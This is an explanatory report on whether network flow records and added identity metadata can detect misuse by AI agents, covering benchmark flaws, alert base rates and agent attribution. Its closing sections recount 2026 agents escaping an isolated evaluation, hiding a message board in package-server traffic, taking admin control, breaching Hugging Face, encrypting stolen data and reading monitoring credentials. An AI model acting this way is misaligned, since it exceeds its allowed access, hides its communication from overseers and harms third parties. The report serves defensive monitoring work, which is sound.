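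Password guessing appears in flow records as a long run of nearly identical short flows from one source to one port, because each failed login to a service such as SSH opens a connection, exchanges about the same number of packets and closes. A detector can count these flows without reading the passwords. A much longer flow at the end may mean that a guess succeeded.

The count is less useful for website login forms, because a program can submit many guesses over one connection and leave a single record. Slow guessing can also stay under the threshold. An agent that retries an expired credential in a loop may set off a false alarm.

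### How much the payload adds

Researchers have long tried to improve on plain flow records without decrypting traffic. In 2016, Blake Anderson and David McGrew of Cisco used enriched metadata to identify malware in encrypted connections, combining flow features with readable fields from the TLS handshake and with related DNS and web traffic. Many later detectors take a similar approach.

Newer experiments have tested how much worse a detector performs without the payload, with conflicting results. *IoT-AMLHP* (2025), which deals with malicious traffic from connected devices, reports no substantial drop in performance, although the researchers still considered the payload important for certain attacks. *Multi-view Correlation-aware Network Traffic Detection on Flow Hypergraph* (2025) reports a significant drop on several datasets.

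Part of the explanation may be that only some payload bytes are useful. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026), the researchers scrambled different parts of the payload in a collection of TLS traffic and then asked a model to identify the application:

| Scrambled part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every packet | 63% |
| First packet only | 61% |
| Every packet except the first | 89% |

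The first packet held the server's side of the TLS handshake, and the later ones held mostly encrypted data. *SoK* (2025), a "systematization of knowledge" about encrypted-traffic classifiers, describes the opposite experiment, in which two leading classifiers received only the encrypted payload. Accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for one and from 0.60 to 0.30 for the other.

For encrypted traffic, most of the useful payload seems to be in the readable handshake, whose main fields a company can store as enriched metadata. Keeping the encrypted remainder adds little to detection. Neither experiment tested decrypted content, which is a much richer source.

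### Why benchmark scores are too high

Papers on flow-based detection often report accuracy above 99%. Several critiques from 2025 and 2026 found that many of these scores depend on flaws in the test data.

CIC-IDS-2017, one of the most popular datasets, contains five days of laboratory traffic from 25 simulated employees and several kinds of staged attack. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) tried a very basic method on it. For each new flow, the method finds the most similar flow in the training data, comparing only the sizes, directions and times of the first packets, and copies its label. After some tuning, it reached 99.84%, against 99.93% for the best published model.

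The basic method does so well because the data is full of duplicates. Jerabek and colleagues examined 12 datasets and found that over 50% of the samples were redundant in more than half of them. Researchers usually split the data at random, which puts copies of the same flow in both the training set and the test set. On a dataset of encrypted DNS traffic, the basic method scored 98.7% with a random split. When the team put different DNS resolvers in the two sets, the score fell to 79.6%.

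Some duplicates also have contradictory labels. In CIC-IDS-2017, 52% of the malicious flows had the same packet sequence as a benign flow, as did 60% in another popular dataset, UNSW-NB15. A detector that catches all of those malicious flows must also flag the matching benign ones, so its false-positive rate is at least 9.1% on the first dataset and 2.7% on the second. Jerabek and colleagues suspect labelling mistakes, but if the labels are right, no detector could separate these flows using packet sizes, directions and times alone.

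Other critiques concern shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in one dataset but have nothing to do with the behaviour a detector is supposed to recognize. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of TCP timestamps, which can identify a mobile app in one dataset and then fail when devices randomize them. Researchers have found several more:

- The creators of CIC-IDS-2017 ran particular attacks on particular days and at particular times. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) suggests that features correlated with time may therefore give the attacks away.
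- In a popular dataset of VPN traffic, the transport-layer identifier alone distinguishes nearly all the traffic of several file-transfer applications, according to *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026).
- Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test sets. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points, or by only about 8 when they masked the identifying fields.

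Labels can also lower the highest score a classifier can achieve. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, another review under the same abbreviation, audited 14 benchmarks and found that six gave every flow in a recording session the same label, even where nothing tied a flow to that label. On the public datasets of this kind where they could calculate the effect, the highest possible balanced accuracy (the average across classes) for a classifier using only sizes and timing ranged from 0.56 to 0.76. A reported score well above that limit suggests that the model used a shortcut.

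*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, strongly links these flaws to poor results in real operation. A determined attacker can make the results worse. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) classes 42 of the 82 features in a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 as controllable by the attacker. A score of 99% on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that flow-based detection works, though none of the critiques proves that it fails.

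### A test on agent traffic

Li and colleagues' dataset of agent runs is better suited to the question. They masked the network addresses and tested 13 existing methods on 209 runs, 20 of which were misuse. The misuse involved attacking a web application, writing malicious code and trying to evade a sandbox.

All 13 methods exceeded 90% accuracy, but so would a detector that called every run harmless, which would score 90.4% and catch no misuse. One method also scored 90.4% and caught 3 of the 20 misuse runs, and seven methods caught fewer than half. Deep Fingerprinting did much better, catching 17 with two false alarms.

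Results also depended on the kind of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the web attacks but none of the malicious coding or sandbox evasion. Attacking a website produces unusual connections, whereas an agent that writes malware exchanges much the same traffic with its model as other coding agents do. Four other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so the traffic contained some signs of misuse even in the coding cases. As examples, Li and colleagues mention repeated attempts to get around security measures, additional model calls and changes of strategy.

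A company with only flow records would probably do worse than the best of these results. Deep Fingerprinting and the other strong performers use the sequence of individual packets, which flow records omit. FlowLens, which uses compact flow statistics, caught 4 of the 20. The training and test runs came from the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how well any method would catch a new kind of misuse.

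### Why most alerts can be false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of monitored events that are malicious, is low enough. Suppose 20 of the company's 2 million daily flows are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it will raise about 20 true alerts and 2,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking all of them would take about 337 hours of work.

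Now suppose the company scores each agent once a day instead. Two of its 1,000 agents are misbehaving, and the detector has the same error rates:

| | Scoring flows | Scoring agents |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious events | 20 | 2 |
| True alerts | 19.8 | 1.98 |
| False alerts | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1% | 66% |

In both columns, a malicious event is 990 times as likely to raise an alert as a harmless one (0.99 / 0.001). The columns differ because the base rate of malicious events is 1 in 100,000 for flows and 1 in 500 for agents.

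Achieving the same error rates for agents takes some work, though. If the company flags an agent whenever any of its 2,000 daily flows raises an alert, a harmless agent has an 86% chance (1 − 0.999^2,000) of being flagged each day. The company would flag about 860 harmless agents daily.

The company has to combine the evidence from each agent's flows. A harmless agent will have about two flagged flows a day by chance. If each misbehaving agent makes ten malicious connections a day, it will have about twelve. If the company raised an alert only when an agent had at least eight flagged flows in a day, it would catch nearly every misbehaving agent and wrongly flag about 0.1% of the others, which roughly matches the table.

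This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because whatever made one harmless flow look suspicious will probably recur in the next. The rule also misses attacks that involve very few connections. An agent that leaked a password in a single connection would have about three flagged flows and almost certainly go undetected. A sensible company would usually count flags per agent, but raise an immediate alert for even one connection to a known malicious address.

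False-alarm rates as low as 0.1% are also difficult to verify. Several of the methods that Li and colleagues tested raised no false alarms, but the test had only 189 harmless runs, so their true rates could be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the company would have 16 false alarms a day with 1,000 agents, for every two real cases.

### EINSTEIN, from flow records to signatures

The US government has used both kinds of monitoring on a large scale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs EINSTEIN, which protects the networks of civilian federal agencies. According to CISA's *EINSTEIN*, the first version, developed in 2003, records and analyses flow records at the gateways between agencies and the internet. CISA compares it to a camera that records cars entering and leaving a facility. EINSTEIN 2, deployed in 2008, also searches the traffic for signatures,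 which are known patterns of malicious data.

EINSTEIN 2 generates about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and CISA says its staff evaluate each one. Even at a minute per alert, that would take 500 hours a day. CISA doesn't state on the same page how many alerts turn out to be real attacks, so the alert count alone can't be used to judge whether signatures work better than flow records.

The Government Accountability Office's *Information Security* (2016) found that EINSTEIN, the US government's intrusion detection system, had only a limited ability to detect malicious activity. The system compared traffic with signatures but did not look for deviations from a baseline of normal behaviour, even though the programme had been collecting flow records for over a decade. It did not monitor several types of traffic, and its signatures missed threats that exploited many common vulnerabilities.

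The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the programme, also had no measures of how accurate or effective its detection was. FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016) reported that the programme had cost $1.2 billion through the 2014 fiscal year. The auditors concluded that the department could not describe the programme's value.

CISA has since retired EINSTEIN's third stage, which blocked attacks, but still runs the flow monitoring and the signatures. It uses the flow records both to detect incidents and to investigate them. Judging by the audit, a company that buys content inspection still needs a baseline, and either method needs regular testing against known attacks.

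### Whether an agent has a normal baseline

Many of these detectors rely on differences between human and automated behavior. DISCLOSURE is based on the assumption that legitimate clients are inactive at night and stop contacting a server that doesn't answer. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) justifies its timing features on the grounds that automated attacks and normal human traffic have very different gaps between packets. When the legitimate user is an AI agent, legitimate traffic is automated too, so working at 3 a.m. or opening ten connections in a second is no longer suspicious.

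Agents do have habits of their own. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), the researchers found that the order of an agent's steps and the delays of its tools leave recognizable patterns in the volume and timing of its traffic. The difficulty is that the pattern changes with the task. The figures from Li and colleagues give these averages:

| Type of task | Flows per run | Data per run |
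|---|---|---|
| Coding and data analysis | 40 | 65 MB |
| General questions | 88 | 16 MB |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 50 | 10 MB |
| Operating applications | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 132 | 74 MB |

A single baseline for all agents would be nearly useless for detecting misuse here. The average misuse run opened fewer connections than a run that operated applications, and transferred only slightly more data than a coding run. Compared with a baseline for question-answering agents alone, it transferred more than four times the usual amount of data.

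A baseline of normal traffic is probably easier to set for an agent with one narrow job than for an employee, but probably harder for a general-purpose agent that may write code in the morning and operate a web application in the afternoon. A model update can also change every agent's behaviour at once, which rarely happens with a workforce.

With agents, unlike with people, companies can run hundreds of typical tasks in a test environment and record the flows to get a baseline before the agent touches any real systems. They can repeat this after each update, though it takes some computing time. Li and colleagues collected their whole dataset for $2,176.50, or about 70 cents a run.

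## Identifying which agent made a connection, and for whom

Counting suspicious flows per agent cut the false alarms in the last section's example from 2,000 a day to one, but this works only if the company knows which agent opened each connection. A flow record doesn't include that information. The record of the GitHub push gives 10.0.1.5 as the sender, and an investigator needs other evidence to trace that address to a machine, the machine to a program, and the program to the person who asked for the work.

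### Why an address does not identify an agent

An address usually belongs to one machine at a time inside a company's network, but many machines may share one outside it. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address can represent hundreds or even thousands of people, because internet providers, VPNs and proxies put many customers behind it. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues examined a day of requests to Cloudflare's network, excluding bots, and found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of the requests. If a website reports an attack from the address that a developer's agent was using at home, the attacker could be another customer of the same internet provider.

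Identifying the right machine may not be enough to identify the agent. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) notes that several agents can share one device, and one agent can use several devices and connections at once. On a laptop, agents usually run under the employee's own account. Elastic, a software company, describes monitoring its own developers' coding agents in *13 million tool calls*, which points out that security tools on the machine can't distinguish an agent from the developer who started it and whose account it uses. The push to GitHub would appear under the developer's name whether the developer typed the command or the agent ran it.

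Destination addresses are just as ambiguous. In February 2025, fewer than 0.2% of domains under .com, .net and .org had an IPv4 address to themselves, according to Habib and colleagues. The share was higher for popular sites, at 9% of the top million and 19% of the top 100. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served nearly 10 million live domains. In 2022, Austrian courts had several websites blocked by address. Those addresses belonged to Cloudflare and were shared with thousands of unrelated sites, which people in Austria could no longer reach. An address blocklist for agents could also block unrelated sites, on a smaller scale.

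The address of an agent's model is also easy to change. Canale and Soulis observe that most agents let the user switch between providers, resellers and relays with one environment variable. If the agent runs in the cloud, its own address is ambiguous too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes several layers of ownership. The platform publishes the address as its own, the agent's operator publishes it again, and little ties it to the company renting the machine.

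If an agent harms someone outside its own company, the affected service has the traffic and the model vendor has logs tied to accounts, but neither can match the two alone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap and cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

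### The behavioural-twin argument

A company might hope to recognise agents by their behaviour and ignore names and addresses altogether. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't fully work. They describe the observable footprint of a program *p* as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behaviour of program p, which includes the processes it starts, the files it accesses, and the number, duration, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), consists of names, such as the software's product name and publisher, the remote service's domain or dedicated address range, and the values of configuration variables.

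Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave the same way but have different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same result. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program.

A twin is easy to construct. If an agent keeps a connection open to a model and passes commands to a shell, replacing the model with a package registry produces an ordinary automation script with the same processes and connections. Canale and Soulis admit that the formal statement is trivial and that real software rarely matches an agent exactly. But a lot of it comes close. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over TLS and runs their install scripts in a shell, much as an agent might.

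The argument is weaker against a detector with more detailed data. Models stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. Both patterns count as behaviour, and ordinary scripts mostly lack them. A flow record preserves neither pattern. The only part of ι it contains for the remote service is the destination address, so the twin problem is worst for flow records when many services share that address.

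### Testing detectors on agents and their twins

Canale and Soulis tested the argument with Agent Detector, an open-source program they wrote for Windows. It is designed to run every hour, list the running processes and their connections, and compare the remote services with a 184-entry catalogue of AI services. If a process is connected to a model and has started a shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It doesn't read prompts or files.

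The test used three groups of programs, each observed for 24 seconds per run:

- **12 synthetic agents.** Most kept a connection open to a real model service, sent it a request with an invalid key every five seconds, and passed a harmless command to a shell each time.
- **3 AI components.** These were not agents by themselves. One was a script that called a model but had no tools.
- **9 benign workloads.** Three were twins, made by pointing the agent scripts at the Python package index, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph. Five were developer tasks such as `npm install` and `git clone`, and the last was a loop of Git commands that had inherited a setting for a model's address.

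The comparison included a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flags an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that has an open connection on port 443 and has started a shell. The broader one flags any process that does so. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times, and the table gives the majority outcome:

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
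|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, which keep TLS connections open and start shells. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins, because their remote services were not in its catalogue.

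Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They ran the test on a single workstation with so few programs that the 95% confidence intervals for precision and recall both extend down to 74%. In earlier runs, Agent Detector had flagged the Git loop and missed four of the agents. They corrected it after those runs, so those five cases no longer test it independently. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and a repeat with administrator rights found 11 of the 12. In separate trials it missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

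### Evidence that expires within minutes

Agent Detector identifies remote services in two ways. Anthropic publishes an address range that it uses only for its API, so the address is enough to identify the service. OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the aggregator OpenRouter are behind content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated sites. For these, Agent Detector searches the laptop's DNS cache for a catalogued domain name that recently resolved to the address.

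The cache keeps such names for one to five minutes. Canale and Soulis kept 12 agent connections open for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. Agent Detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds, although all 12 were still open. OpenAI's entries lasted a minute at most, and in one of three repetitions Agent Detector never identified the connection. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

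Agent Detector can miss agents that connect intermittently. One test agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

Both problems come from checking only now and then. Canale and Soulis suggest continuous logging instead, for instance with Sysmon, a Windows tool that can record each DNS query and connection together with the process responsible. The company can also match its own DNS resolver's log to flow records later, although if a machine looked up two names at the same address, it would be unclear which one a connection was for. Ordinary flow records would help with short-lived agents, because an exporter at the network exit would record the connections of a five-second agent that an hourly scan missed, unless the exporter samples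 packets.

### Ways to add an identity without keeping content

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own network address. If the company runs every agent in a separate container or virtual machine with its own network interface, existing flow records identify the agent without new fields. In the record of the GitHub push, `eni-1235b8ca123456789` would then refer to one agent. Internal addresses are free, but public ones that outsiders could recognise are harder to get. Meunier and Major describe buying dedicated blocks as expensive and slow, and a block may come with a bad reputation from its previous users. The company also has to log which agent had which address and when, because containers start and stop.

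Alternatively, each agent can have its own login on an outgoing proxy. The agent asks the proxy to connect to `github.com`, and the proxy logs the login and the domain, then forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it. This needs no root certificate and records the domain even if the agent uses Encrypted Client Hello. The firewall must block direct connections, or agents could bypass the proxy. Flow records made beyond the proxy show the proxy's address as the source, not the agent's, so the company must keep the proxy's log to identify the agent.

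For agents on laptops, a connection log on the host can supply the process name missing from the flow record. The log includes the local port, so an analyst can match it to the flow record from port 49761, provided the exporter made that record before any address translation. Many agents run inside `python.exe`, `node.exe` or a code editor, so the process name is often too general and the log needs to include parent processes too. Parent processes can also mislead an analyst. An AI coding agent was operating Canale and Soulis's test bench, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed a test program to that agent, which was in fact the program's ancestor. Canale and Soulis also found that background services of Claude Desktop and Codex ran whether or not anybody was using the applications, so a running process doesn't prove that anyone was using the application.

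Some coding agents can report their own identity through hooks, which run an outside script at set points, such as before each shell command. Elastic's script for the coding agent Cursor records the user, machine, agent and session. The script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in about two months. It leaves out prompts, file contents and model responses, so Elastic calls the result metadata, but it records whole command lines, which are tool-call arguments and can contain a password or a customer's name. A company that wants identity without content would need to drop the command lines and file paths. Developers with administrator rights can disable the script, so Elastic treats a machine that stays active but stops sending events as a warning sign.

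Directory identities are better for showing who is responsible. Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that Microsoft gives each managed agent an Entra Agent ID, an entry in the company's account directory with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. However, the owner may not be the person who assigned a particular task. TLS normally encrypts the credentials an agent presents to a service, so the company has to match the sign-in log to flow records by time and address. Scalzi also recommends a setting that collects snippets of users' prompts. A company that wants only identities would have to leave it off.

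Signed requests identify an agent to the websites it visits. Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major are drafting in a working group of the internet's main standards body, has three steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each HTTP request with the matching private key and includes that web address in a header.
3. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature.

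The website can then recognise the agent even if its IP address changes. A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. The protocol doesn't identify the user either. A minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page or the data sent, so anyone who copies it can use it for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours.

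The signature is in the encrypted HTTP headers, so it never appears in a flow record. The company would have to get it from the destination's logs or a decrypting proxy. A website can also tell kinds of agent apart without signatures, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) showed for six kinds. However, this identifies the product, not its owner.

For an agent that doesn't sign its requests, Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read. The agent passes the code to its model, and the vendor searches a short period of its logs for the account that sent it. The victim doesn't need to capture any content itself, but the vendor must keep readable inputs for that long. The method would therefore fail under zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or outputs once it has processed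 a request.

| Addition | New information | Where the company finds it | Can it go in a flow record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own network address | agent | network exit | yes, already there |
| Own proxy login | agent, destination domain | proxy log | yes, if the proxy writes the record |
| Process log or hooks | program, user account, session | host | yes, after matching |
| Directory identity | agent, owner | sign-in log | yes, after matching |
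| Signed request | web address of the agent's keys | destination or decrypting proxy | not from encrypted traffic alone |

### One record with an agent and a task identifier

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent in its own container, and the software that starts the agent gives every task a number. Leaving out the account and logging fields, the record of the push might look like this:

`10.0.1.5 203.0.113.5 49761 443 6 31 18940 1796119200 1796119203 agent=coding-07 task=INV-2291`

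| Fields available | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Flow record only | Some program at 10.0.1.5 sent 18,940 bytes to 203.0.113.5 |
| Plus the agent identifier | The coding agent's container sent them, so the developer probably didn't make the push by hand |
| Plus the task identifier | The push happened during the invoice date fix, along with every other connection that has the same number |

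The task identifier helps most. Coding runs in Li and colleagues' dataset averaged about 40 flows, few enough for an investigator to read them all instead of searching the fleet's 2 million daily records. A connection to a server unrelated to fixing dates would stand out. The company could also compare each task with others of the same type, which avoids the problem of using one baseline for every agent.

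These identifiers are reliable only if software outside the agent's control assigns them, because a hijacked agent could falsify a task number it assigned itself. Sub-agents also have to inherit their parent's task number, or their connections will look like separate tasks.

The same fields make the record much more personal. A container address reveals little about anyone, but `INV-2291` could be a ticket assigned to a named developer. If each developer had one agent making 22 runs a day, as estimated earlier, the employer would have the approximate start, end and destinations of 22 pieces of that person's work each day. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even their hourly reports, which list tools but not activities, form a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Elastic considers its hook logs useful in aggregate but sensitive for individuals, and gives full access only to the small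 team that runs them.

The company could use random task numbers and keep the list that links them to people in a separate file, opened only during an investigation. This would stop an analyst from casually tracking a colleague's activity, but an employer with access to both files could still do so.

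## Misuse that flow records cannot show, tested on the agent incidents of 2026

Agent and task identifiers help an investigator find the right flow records. But an agent can do its assigned work and leak a secret during the same task, from the same container, to the same destination. Both connections would have the same identifiers and would differ only in the data the agent sent.

### Two uploads with the same record

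Suppose the invoice agent makes two 40 KB uploads to GitHub. The first is a routine commit with the date fix and its tests. The second is a file of the company's passwords and API keys, pushed to a stranger's public repository. At 50 bytes per key, 40 KB can hold 800 keys.

| | Routine commit | Leak of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Destination address and port | 203.0.113.5, port 443 | the same |
| Data sent | 40 KB | the same |
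| Domain name | `github.com` | the same |
| Agent and task | `coding-07`, `INV-2291` | the same |
| Repository | `example-org/invoices` | a stranger's |
| Files | code and tests | passwords and API keys |

A plain flow record contains the first two rows, and an enriched one can contain the first four. The last two require readable content. Any rule that uses only the record has to flag both uploads or neither, as with the behavioural twins that Canale and Soulis described.

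A better detector wouldn't help. Suppose the company's agents make 20,000 uploads like these a day, and two of them are leaks. The chance that a given upload is a leak is 1 in 10,000, and looking at its flow record doesn't change that. To be sure of finding both leaks, the company would have to investigate all 20,000 uploads. With access to the content, it could search for strings that look like keys, which is fairly easy because many services start their keys with a recognisable prefix.

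This argument applies to single records, but other records from the same task may show signs of misuse. If the agent fetched the passwords from a central vault just before the upload, the task's records would include a connection to the vault, which has nothing to do with fixing dates. Linking records by task can recover some of the lost evidence, but it doesn't help if the agent found the passwords in a local file.

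### A confidential document in 2 KB

A company might accept that it will miss small leaks and rely on upload limits to catch large ones. These limits work reasonably well against a thief who copies whole files, but a language model can first condense a document, keeping the important facts in a small fraction of the bytes.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential 300-page contract, about 600 KB of text, and posts a 2 KB summary on an outside website. That is roughly 330 words, enough for the parties, the price and the termination terms. If the agent normally uploads 50 MB a day to destinations other than its model, with a standard deviation of 10 MB, a limit three standard deviations above average would be 80 MB. The summary adds 1/5,000 of a standard deviation to the day's total. A limit low enough to catch it would also catch almost everything else the agent sends, including the 18,940-byte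 push from the first example.

The large transfer in this case looks harmless. The agent sends the whole contract to its model, but the company expects heavy traffic there.

Content capture doesn't automatically solve the problem. Many data-loss tools search outgoing text for passages copied from confidential files, and a summary in new words may contain none. A person or another model would have to read the summary and recognise its source. Reading the upload doesn't help if the agent encrypts the data first. OpenAI says its agents did this during the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, when they encrypted a 16 MB private archive and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. A proxy that decrypts network traffic would have recorded only the encrypted parts, though a log of the agents' commands could reveal what they contained.

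### Sorting misuse by the evidence that reveals it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven harm areas. One of them is distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic doesn't sort the areas by their visibility on a network, so the table is an inference from what each activity involves:

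| Harm area | Likely trace in flow records | Evidence needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | scans, unfamiliar destinations, bulk transfers | often the flow records themselves |
| Surveillance | steady collection from many accounts or cameras | the people watched, and the purpose |
| Distillation | heavy, sustained traffic to a model | the requests and the use of the answers |
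| Scams and fraud | little beyond ordinary messaging | the messages |
| Influence operations | little beyond ordinary posting | the posts and the accounts behind them |
| Biological misuse | ordinary traffic to a model | the questions and answers |
| Conventional weapons development | ordinary traffic to a model | the questions, answers and designs |

Cyber operations leave the clearest traces because the attacker has to reach other people's machines. In Anthropic's report, a group that the company links to Russian espionage scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. Transfers that large should appear in any flow records the victims kept at their network exits.

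Flow records may have an advantage over signatures here. The espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products stopped detecting it. Rebuilding malware changes the patterns that signatures match, but it doesn't reduce the number of bytes the attacker steals.

Other parts of these operations would be much harder to see in flow records. The espionage group got into cloud email accounts by abusing the services' legitimate sign-in process. A ShinyHunters affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Even at 5 KB per set, that is only about 10 MB. A thief who signs in with a stolen token makes much the same connection as the real user, though perhaps from an unfamiliar address.

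With fraud, influence operations and dangerous advice, the harm depends on what the text means. Someone asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and a student asking for help with biology homework both send a few kilobytes to the same provider and receive a few more. Anthropic mentions a network of fake dating apps that defrauded their users. An agent writing to those users could produce the same traffic as a customer-service agent.

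A company can't use these cases to estimate what share of misuse it would miss with flow records alone. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. It also found them with a model provider's access to readable requests, so its sample may include many operations that a network monitor would never have detected.

### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

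In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended the test environment to be isolated from the internet, and agents could install software there from an internal package server, Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before the breach.

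Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board on the package server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

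A port sweep is among the easiest things to detect from flow records, although OpenAI doesn't specify what data its tool used. The alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders learned at the time that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. Capturing more content might have made the danger more obvious, but the immediate failure was the decision to let the run continue.

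Monitoring systems raised the next alert on 5 July, because the agents had sent the package server so many requests that it became unavailable late on 4 July. This time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, eight days after responders had identified it.

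Flow records can also show an unusual volume of traffic to one server. An analyst with only those records would have had trouble telling misuse from a broken installation script that kept retrying, but could at least have asked somebody to check.

### A message board inside permitted traffic

On 8 July, agents created another message board on the rebuilt server by writing messages as directory names. They needed only the access that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. A flow record of a message being posted would have the same two addresses, port and protocol as a record of a package being fetched, so an allowlist would allow both.

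METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents split many of the files into fragments, so the board contained about 1.2 million entries, or very roughly 1,000 per agent.

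So many entries might have produced an unusual number of connections, or an unusual ratio of uploads to downloads. A company that knew how its agents normally install packages could have set a baseline for both. But one connection can carry many requests, so there may have been far fewer flow records than entries. The records also would not have shown which agents were communicating with each other, because each agent's connection ended at the package server.

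The messages would, however, have appeared in logs that record the path of each request, as web server logs often do, because the agents put their messages in the path. OpenAI gives an invented example of the general technique, in which an agent uses a web address to offer the answer to one test question and ask for the answer to another. A company that logs full web addresses, perhaps regarding them as metadata, would have recorded the agents' conversation, but a log of domain names alone would not have included it.

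### The breach, and the alert that came eight days later

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. A program they installed there checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds. DISCLOSURE, the system for finding malware's controlling servers, looks for such regular check-ins in flow records, but these went to Hugging Face's own platform, which its machines would be expected to contact. If the program also kept one connection open between requests, flow records would not have shown the five-second pattern.

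On 12 July, agents also copied a 731 MB private file into OpenAI's environment through the package server. A download that large would stand out in most records, but it might not among package downloads, which can be just as large.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its security tool detected unusual API calls about identity and access permissions from the package server's accounts. A company needs a log of individual API calls to detect such activity, because a flow record would show only an encrypted connection to the service that received the calls.

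By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials against the tool, but the theft is a good reason to store monitoring records on a system that agents can't reach.

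### How Hugging Face noticed, and how the two companies made the link

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company uses a language model to separate real signals in its security telemetry from daily noise. Correlating several signals revealed the compromise. The company doesn't say whether those signals came from flow records, server logs or something else, so the detection isn't evidence for any one of these sources.

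According to METR, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after the breach began and six days before OpenAI's alert. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it had responded more slowly than it wanted.

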